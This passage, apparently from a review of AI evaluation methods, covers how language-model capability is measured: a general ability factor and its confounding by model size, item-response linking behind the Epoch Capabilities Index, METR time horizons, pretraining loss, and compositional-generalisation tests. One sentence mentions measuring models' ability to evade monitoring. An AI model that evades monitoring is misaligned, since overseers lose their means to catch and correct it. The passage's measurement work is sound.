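Larger language models, meaning those with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), generally do better. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard project and linked about 40 per cent of the variation in scores to size.

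An AI model's size may be a confounder, meaning that it affects scores on different tests and makes them move together. Kearns argues that earlier researchers mistook size for an ability. People have no parameter count, so methods designed for human tests don't account for it. When these methods are used to find what AI models' scores have in common, the result may just be a measure of model size.

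Kearns first measured how well size alone predicts each score, using an S-shaped curve:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score from guessing. β sets the size at which a model scores halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. For a multiple-choice test with five options, c is 0.2 and the halfway score is 60 per cent. If α is 1, a model ten times the halfway size would score about 93 per cent, and one a tenth of that size would score about 27 per cent. Size accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in scores on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12 per cent on one about working out who is lying.

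An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks then produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the factors shared. Model size explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was a proxy for size, and that the "Artificial General Ability" reported by Ilić and Gignac probably was too.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size an explicit cause of each ability:

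ability k of model j = wₖ log nⱼ + εₖⱼ

The weight wₖ is the effect of size on that ability, and εₖⱼ is how far the model is above or below what its size predicts. The abilities then determine the test scores, with some error for each test. Kearns also transformed the scores to straighten out the S-shaped curve, and no longer found a dominant factor. Two factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation, and a third for 14 per cent. The first loaded on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on keeping track of changes over several steps. Each began to improve at a larger model size than the one before.

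Other figures in the thesis make these results weaker support for Kearns's argument than they first appear. When Kearns ran the analysis on the transformed scores without the size term, the three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. That is almost the same division as with the size term, so transforming the scores split up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. The split also doesn't prove that there was nothing general in the dominant factor, because Kearns's method allows factors to correlate with one another, and several correlated factors can be parts of one general factor. Including size did improve the results on the standard statistics that balance fit against complexity, but worsened them on those that measure fit alone.

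Kearns checked more directly whether size explains the correlation between tasks by removing its effect from the raw scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do better on one task still tend to do better on the others, and this correlation is about as strong as it is among people. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in how much text the models learned from, which the parameter count doesn't capture.

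Kearns also tested how well the models' estimated abilities predicted their scores on a new task. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the held-out task, and predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. Kearns compared this method with two others, one that summarised the 18 tasks by principal components and one that used only model size.

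| Method | Average squared error for the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns presents this as evidence that the structured model is better than principal components. The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good nearly one time in five. The difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task.

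The bottom row of the table seems more important. Size alone did worse than both other methods on all 19 tasks. Knowing a model's results on other tests added a great deal to knowing its size, which would be unlikely if the common factor were only a stand-in for size.

The factor could track both size and ability, since adding parameters may make a model more capable in general. Age works similarly in children. In a group aged 6 to 16, the older children do better on nearly every mental test because they are more able, and a factor analysis of the whole group would mostly find age. Controlling for size answers the narrower question of whether models of equal size also differ in some general way. That is worth knowing, but a buyer who wants the most capable model has no reason to adjust its score for size.

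For the leading commercial models, outsiders can seldom check any of this. Krakauer found parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models.

### Copies, relatives and shared training data

Many entries on a public leaderboard are not independent. Hardy and colleagues point out that people retrain, merge or compress a small number of base models and submit the results as new models. Suppose a leaderboard contains a hundred variants of one strong base model and a hundred of one weak one. If the strong base model is better on every test, scores on all the tests will correlate strongly across the two hundred entries, even though the leaderboard effectively compares only two base models.

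Ilić and Gignac filtered their sample in three ways to limit close copies, which left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. The results were very similar each time, so close copies probably don't explain the factor. However, the two stricter filters relied on models' names and sizes, which don't always show that models share a base model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controlled for the base model directly, by treating it as a common cause of the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. The analysis still found a general problem-solving ability, which appeared to contribute to following instructions and, through that, to mathematical reasoning.

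Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the scores, using individual questions instead of totals. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark described the data well and predicted held-back answers better than a general factor alone. The identity of a model's submitter accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. This could reflect differences in submitters' skill, their training data or how closely they had tuned models to the leaderboard.

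Shared training data, which researchers often mention as an explanation for the general factor, can't fully explain it as usually stated. Even unrelated base models learn from much the same text, since most of it comes from the internet, but correlations come from differences between models, and text used to train every model doesn't create any. A better version of the explanation is that some developers use more or better text, which helps on many tests at once. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and may prepare their models for all of them together. To separate these effects from a general ability, someone would have to train a set of models on deliberately different material and test them. The studies described here could only analyse the scores of existing models.

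### Many models and one model

Even if researchers ruled out all these rival explanations, they would know only that models differ from one another along one main dimension, not whether any particular model contains a single general ability.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in people's test scores without any general ability, if each test draws on a large sample of small, separate mental processes. Suppose there are 100 such processes, whose strengths vary independently from person to person. Each test uses 80 of them, chosen at random, and the score is their sum. Any two tests will have about 64 processes in common, so they will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. By the same arithmetic as before, five such tests have a first eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so one component accounts for 84 per cent of the variation, even though nothing in the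 example corresponds to g.

Two later theories lead to a similar conclusion. In process overlap theory, different tests require some of the same mental processes, which is enough to make their scores correlate. In the theory of mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books.

Thomson's account might also apply to language models. Almost every benchmark requires a model to understand a written question, keep track of several facts and give its answer in the right format. Even if models differ in each of these skills separately, their scores on different benchmarks will still be correlated. Researchers cannot use total scores alone to tell whether the correlations come from several shared skills or a single ability, because both explanations predict the same correlations.

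A group of models can show a strong general factor even if they all do badly on every test. If three models score 5, 10 and 15 per cent on every test, their scores are perfectly correlated across tests, and one factor accounts for all the variation. If every model scored 95 per cent on every test, the scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no factor, even though every model did well on all of them.

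A system can score high on the factor and still have large gaps between its results on different kinds of tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 does between puzzles and games. A correlation of 0.73 across hundreds of models is compatible with many such cases, so finding out whether a given system is one of them requires evidence about where that system succeeds and fails.

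## How are systems compared when the tests keep being outgrown?

Studies of the general factor need models that have all taken the same tests, but models released several years apart seldom have. Krakauer, for example, found scores on all four chosen benchmarks for little more than half of 39 models. Testers tend to drop a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that the best systems all score too high for it to separate them. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). ARC-AGI-3 was saturated in about six months.

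A test can also fail to separate systems because it is too hard. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A chart of WinoGrande scores would therefore level off even as models kept improving, and switching to FrontierMath would lower every score even though no model had become worse.

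### Linking two tests

Exam boards have a similar problem when different students sit different papers. Many of them use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. The basic formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The slope a sets how sharply the chance of success changes as ability passes difficulty. With a slope of 1, a system of ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance on a test of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent.

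The formula implies that scores saturate when systems' abilities are far above a test's difficulty. Systems with abilities of 4 and 6 would score 98.2 and 99.8 per cent on a test of difficulty 0, a gap that a few badly written questions could hide. On a test of difficulty 5, the same systems would score 27 and 73 per cent.

Two tests can be linked if some systems have taken both. In this invented example, systems A and C have no test in common:

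| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | not taken |
| System B | 88% | 27% |
| System C | not taken | 73% |

If both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test's difficulty is set at 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. B scored 27 per cent on the new test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 3. C scored 73 per cent on it, so C's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. C would probably have scored 98 per cent on the old test, and A about 5 per cent on the new one.

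The comparison of A with C depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it on questions like those in the old test, B would look more able than it is. The new test would then seem harder than it is, and C more able. Such errors matter less when many systems have taken both tests, but the tests must also measure much the same ability. If the old test were about poetry and the new one about algebra, B's two scores would be little help in judging which test was harder.

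### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, linked 38 benchmarks in this way. Google DeepMind funded the work. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. They combined results from Epoch AI's own tests with results from other sources, and dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. This left 179 models and 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

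Ho and colleagues used the basic formula with a model's average score on a benchmark in place of its chance of answering a single question correctly, because many testers do not publish results question by question. A computer then adjusts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Many solutions fit equally well. For example, adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. They therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

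This choice sets the unit of the original scale. Each additional unit of capability multiplies a model's predicted odds of a right answer on WinoGrande by about 2.7. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The zero point is arbitrary, and another reference benchmark would give a different ratio between these scores, so they don't show that GPT-5 is two-thirds more capable. The published index uses larger numbers for the same kind of scale.

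Ho and colleagues calculated error bars by moving one model's estimated capability up or down until the fit was 5 per cent worse. This shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it isn't a confidence interval. Epoch AI has since published intervals for the index. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on them.

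The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they wanted to see how far the simplest version would go. The formula fit the scores fairly well, accounting on average for 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

Some of its errors have a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same data and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The first was close to the index, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness", meaning good at code but poor at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI score can therefore be useful for quite different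 things.

A scale that can rank systems may not be able to measure how fast they are improving. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This finding is meaningful only if a unit at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down, and that equal spacing comes only from the scale's formula. When Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on simulated histories with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of them.

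### Averaging chosen tests

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler index, an average of each system's results on a chosen set of tests. Anyone can follow the calculation, and a buyer who cares about exactly those tests knows what the number means.

The choice of tests can decide the ranking. Suppose system X scores 90 per cent on a coding test and 40 on a mathematics test, while system Y scores 60 on both. X leads on average, by 65 to 60. Adding a second mathematics test with the same results would lower X's average to 57, behind Y. The ECI has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight.

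Averages also work poorly when tests become saturated. When a firm replaces a saturated test with a harder one, all the scores drop, so it has to retest the old systems or start a new series. An average also counts a rise from 95 to 96 per cent the same as a rise from 50 to 51, although the first requires nearly six times as much extra ability under the item response formula. That may suit a buyer who wants to know how many tasks a system will complete, but it makes progress near the maximum score look slower than it is.

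### Could a measure from training replace the tests?

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its average error in doing so is its pretraining loss. Loss doesn't have the kind of ceiling that benchmarks have. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to help set common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good answers and completed tasks.

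The figures in the last column of the table come from Ho and colleagues. The others come from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Capability (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | similar for all three Claude models | 130 | 1.81 |
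| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 ("3.6") | similar for all three Claude models | 133 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | similar for all three Claude models | 140 | 2.22 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the AECI. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the OpenAI models but scores well below o1 and o3. Developers can also shift the loss by changing how they organise training or format the test text. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up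 AI research.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, compares them using human working time, a unit that does not depend on any one test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

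METR's suite had 228 tasks by 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. About four professionals usually attempted each task, with much the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements of human times and relied on expert estimates. An AI system typically attempts each task six times, and a program scores the result.

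For each system, METR then fits the item response formula, using the number of times the task length has doubled as the measure of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(horizon / task length)))

For example, a system might have a 4-hour horizon and a slope b of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, the task has to be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 48 minutes long. By the same formula, the 99 per cent horizon would be just over a minute. METR doesn't report that figure, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

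METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". The two hours in a 2-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every 2-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

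### Twelve hours, or somewhere between 5 and 66

| System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

Understanding AI noted that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test suite was nearly saturated. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

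Tasks can always be made longer, so a time horizon is supposed to avoid the ceiling that other scores have, but somebody has to build the longer tasks and find people to do them. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours. If a system succeeds on most of the suite, the data can show that its horizon is at least several hours but can hardly show whether it is 20 hours or 60. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

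METR released new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a suite that included more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra's horizon as about a work week and the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a horizon reported as 40 hours could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours.

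### Other kinds of work

METR has repeated the analysis outside software and found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the time horizons differed. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A system might therefore complete coding tasks that take a person a day but fail at tasks in another field that take a person a few minutes.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. METR found little correlation between the two for video understanding, and other researchers found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in such a domain, because a system that fails a 5-minute task may well succeed at a 5-hour one.

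The November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR bases its time horizon mainly on such tasks.

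### Criticisms of the horizon

The first criticism in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It also compares the times its human testers took to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR therefore does not take an 8-hour horizon to mean that a system can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

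According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the 80 per cent horizons that people had extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported from its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to use extrapolated horizons to predict what AI will do in an office. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the long horizons were extrapolations and the companies' tasks were different and messier.

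The human times are another weak point. METR's analysis treats each one as exact and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that lengthens all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. The rate could change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but this possibility is untested.

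*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. The estimated curves also predicted success on held-out task families better than a straight line did.

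Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't use human time as its unit, and after rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. We don't know whether the labels hold for the new, longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours.

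### Do the scales agree?

| Scale | What a step up means |
|---|---|
| ECI, original scale | One unit multiplies the predicted odds on WinoGrande by about 2.7 |
| Averaged index | One point is one more percentage point on average over the chosen tests |
| Time horizon | One doubling means the same success rate on tasks that take people twice as long |
| Pretraining loss | A lower figure means better prediction of text before reinforcement learning |

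The horizon has the unit that is easiest to explain to an outsider, but it covers a narrow range of work. The ECI covers more kinds of test, but its unit means almost nothing to anyone who hasn't used the models.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that the scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for a single benchmark was 62 per cent. Their conversion formula is

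horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, very close to METR's estimate, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, somewhat longer than METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40.

As with the general factor, comparing models released several years apart makes the agreement look stronger. The seven models in the earlier table rank in the same order on the AECI and on the scale of Ho and colleagues, but the two indices use the same method, so the match is better evidence that they are consistent than that either is right.

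There is less evidence for the newest systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that those two models top the ECI, but METR's reported work week is for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. METR also skips some releases, so the same models often can't be compared on both scales. In late 2025 the ten highest-scoring models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the original scale, less than five months of progress at the usual rate. A model that is unusually good at code could easily come first on METR's measure and third or fourth on the ECI. First place on the ECI also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a job. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

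## Can an observer see whether a system breaks its inputs into parts?

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon measure how much a system gets right, not how. The method matters for new inputs, because a system that knows the parts of an input and the rules for joining them can handle combinations it has never seen. Researchers call success on such combinations compositional generalisation.

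An invented command language shows how much this saves. A drumming robot knows four actions: tap, clap, stomp and snap. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action. "And" joins two phrases in the order given, while "after" reverses them, so "clap twice after tap" means one tap followed by two claps. Each action can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 12 phrases. Joining any two of them with "and" or "after" makes another 288 commands, for a total of 300, and commands with three phrases add 6,912 more. A robot that stored whole commands, like Block's lookup table, would need an entry for each, while one that analyses them needs only eight words and the rules for combining them.

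### Three properties and their scores

In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), Vegner, de Souza and colleagues trace systematicity, one of the properties testers look for, to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and argued that it requires structured mental representations. To test the robot for systematicity, a tester trains it on commands that include "clap twice", "tap twice" and "stomp", but never "stomp twice", and then gives it "stomp twice".

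Productivity is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. The tester could train the robot on commands of one or two phrases and test it on commands of three. Substitutivity means that swapping a part for a synonym leaves the result unchanged. If the robot has learned that "pat" is another word for "tap", it should drum the same pattern for "pat twice and clap" as for "tap twice and clap".

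For systematicity and productivity, the score is the percentage of correct responses, which the tester compares with the percentage on ordinary unseen commands. Suppose the robot gets 95 per cent of ordinary commands right but only 60 per cent of the new combinations. If the two sets are otherwise alike, including in length, the 35-point drop comes from the new combinations. For substitutivity, the score is the percentage of matched pairs of commands that get identical responses. If the robot responds identically to 90 of 100 pairs that differ only in using "tap" or "pat", it scores 90 per cent, even if many of those responses are wrong.

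Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues tested all three properties in 2020. They identified five aspects of compositionality and proposed a test for each, according to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). A system can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025), Duneau compared neural networks with models based on quantum circuits, using short stories about people and objects. The two kinds of model scored within 5 per cent of each other on productivity and substitutivity, but differed by at least 10 per cent on systematicity.

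### The compositionality gap

In a factual question, the parts can be steps. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a system can first find France and then its capital. Suppose a tester asks 100 such questions whole and also asks each step separately. The system gets both steps right on 81 questions, and it answers the whole question correctly on 60 of those 81. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that it gets wrong despite knowing both steps:

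gap = (81 − 60) / 81 = 21/81 ≈ 26%

Press and colleagues defined the measure in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). It leaves out the other 19 questions, because a system that doesn't know where the Eiffel Tower is can't combine that fact with another. But if the system answered many of those whole questions correctly, it was probably guessing or using some method other than the two steps.

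*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports results for three small language models on 20 two-step questions. Qwen3-1.7B got every individual step right but only 12 of the whole questions, a gap of 40 per cent. With different wording it got 14, a gap of 30 per cent. Gemma-3-1B also got every step right but only 11 of the whole questions. The models often stopped a step early, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. With only 20 questions, a measured gap of 40 per cent is compatible with a true gap of roughly 20 to 60 per cent.

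### What a test has to hold back

The Eiffel Tower question is a poor test. "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together in many texts, so a model could answer correctly without using France as an intermediate step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One question they kept asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. However, a model might well connect the answer, the United States, with an American actress without working out the year.

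A sound test needs a system that has met every part and every rule but not the combinations being tested. Otherwise, the robot might fail on "stomp twice" because it had never met the word "stomp", or succeed because it remembered the whole phrase from practice. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) shows how much practice can matter. A model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but it failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend if the person belonged to a held-out group.

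Outsiders seldom know what a large language model was trained on. Combinations that a test treats as new may have appeared in the training data, a problem that Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Vegner and colleagues suggest that the strongest claims about systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

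Invented facts prevent leakage but can cause misleading failures. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes how researchers taught made-up facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one, so a tester who used only made-up facts would have underrated them.

### From SCAN to networks that learn new languages

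The best-known early test is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. It contains all 20,910 commands in a language of 13 words, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", and a system has to turn each command into a list of actions.

The meaning of the score depends on how the tester divides these commands between training and testing. Holding some back at random turned out to be a weak test, because even when Lake and Baroni held back 98 per cent, the simple commands in the test still appeared in the training set about eight times on average. In a harder version, the system sees a word such as "run" only on its own in training, and is then tested on longer commands such as "run twice and jump". *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) recounts that the recurrent networks of the time succeeded only when test commands closely resembled those in training. Within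 months of these results, other researchers argued that simple modelling tricks were enough to do well on SCAN, which made later successes hard to interpret.

Hupkes and colleagues used a language of operations on strings of symbols. To test systematicity, they withheld particular pairs of operations from training but included each operation in other combinations. To test productivity, they trained the system on inputs with at most eight operations and tested it on inputs with nine or more. Vegner and colleagues judge the systematicity test fairly undemanding, because the system had probably seen most operations in the same positions during training. They would count it as a test of strong systematicity only if the system had to handle words in positions where it had never seen them.

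A tester can also create a failure by accident. COGS is a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. When other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering, without changing what the formulas meant, the same models did much better on new sentence structures.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a network that seemed to have solved the problem. They had trained it on many small invented languages so that it could work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, rebuilt the network, which got 95.2 per cent of the benchmark's new commands right. But only one of the benchmark's 200 test languages contained a form of rule that was absent from training.

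Willkomm and colleagues then tried languages with two rules, one that keeps the order of two phrases and one that reverses it, much like the robot's "and" and "after". The network's examples included both rules and both ways of mixing them. It could handle a command that used the reversing rule three times in a row, but it almost always failed on commands of the same length that alternated between the rules. It got both the inner part and the outer step right in at least 98.8 per cent of cases when given them separately, but it got the whole command right in at most 2.6 per cent, so its compositionality gap was close to 100 per cent. When "after" came on both sides of "and", it usually replied as if all three joining words had been "after".

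This is strong evidence against the claim that the network had learned to apply rules systematically, because it had seen all the lengths and rule forms in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) also reports failures by the 2023 network on its original test language and on versions with slightly altered rules. But nobody knows how people would do on the commands the network got wrong, and results from a small network trained for one kind of puzzle are weak evidence about a large language model.

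Interactions between steps, as well as longer inputs, can make a problem harder. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven small models to turn one grid of digits into another with moves such as shifting a row or rotating a block of four cells. The largest model solved 79.6 per cent of ordinary unseen problems, but only 55.3 per cent of a set in which the moves often cancelled or hid one another's effects. The gap remained on problems no longer than those in training and almost vanished when the moves barely interacted, so a productivity test that only lengthened the problems would have missed it.

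### CompoST

Schmidt and colleagues built CompoST to test large language models with real facts. A model reads a question and writes a query for DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. For example, "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" together contain everything needed to ask which parent of Malia is married to Robinson's child.

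Schmidt and colleagues made three versions of the test. The training questions covered up to 75 per cent of the links in a full question in the easiest version and up to 25 per cent in the hardest, but every building block appeared in training in all three. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned.

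| Largest share of a full question seen in training | GPT-4o mini after further training | Best model given all the parts in its input |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The steep fall in the middle column suggests that the trained model relied on similarity to its training questions, on which it had scored above 0.9. The scores in the last column fall much less, but they are still low for models that were given every part.

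An F1 score doesn't show whether a model that answered a full question could also answer its parts, so Schmidt and colleagues calculated a separate compositionality score. It gives credit for a correct answer only if the model also correctly answered every smaller question within the full question. It counts a wrong answer against the model if the model correctly answered a set of smaller questions that together covered the full question. When the input didn't include the parts, no model scored above 0.31.

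Schmidt and colleagues say that success would not prove that a model composes, but that failure in such a controlled setting strongly suggests that it doesn't. The claim about failure seems too strong given the experience with COGS, because the models also had to master a query language. All the models date from 2024 and most were small, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

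### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues asked models to state the rule instead of applying it. In their puzzle, an input has four letters, each with two possible values, and each letter decides the contents of four cells in a 4-by-4 grid. The model sees all 16 possible inputs with their grids and writes a program that reproduces the grids. Since the tester withholds no examples, leakage matters much less.

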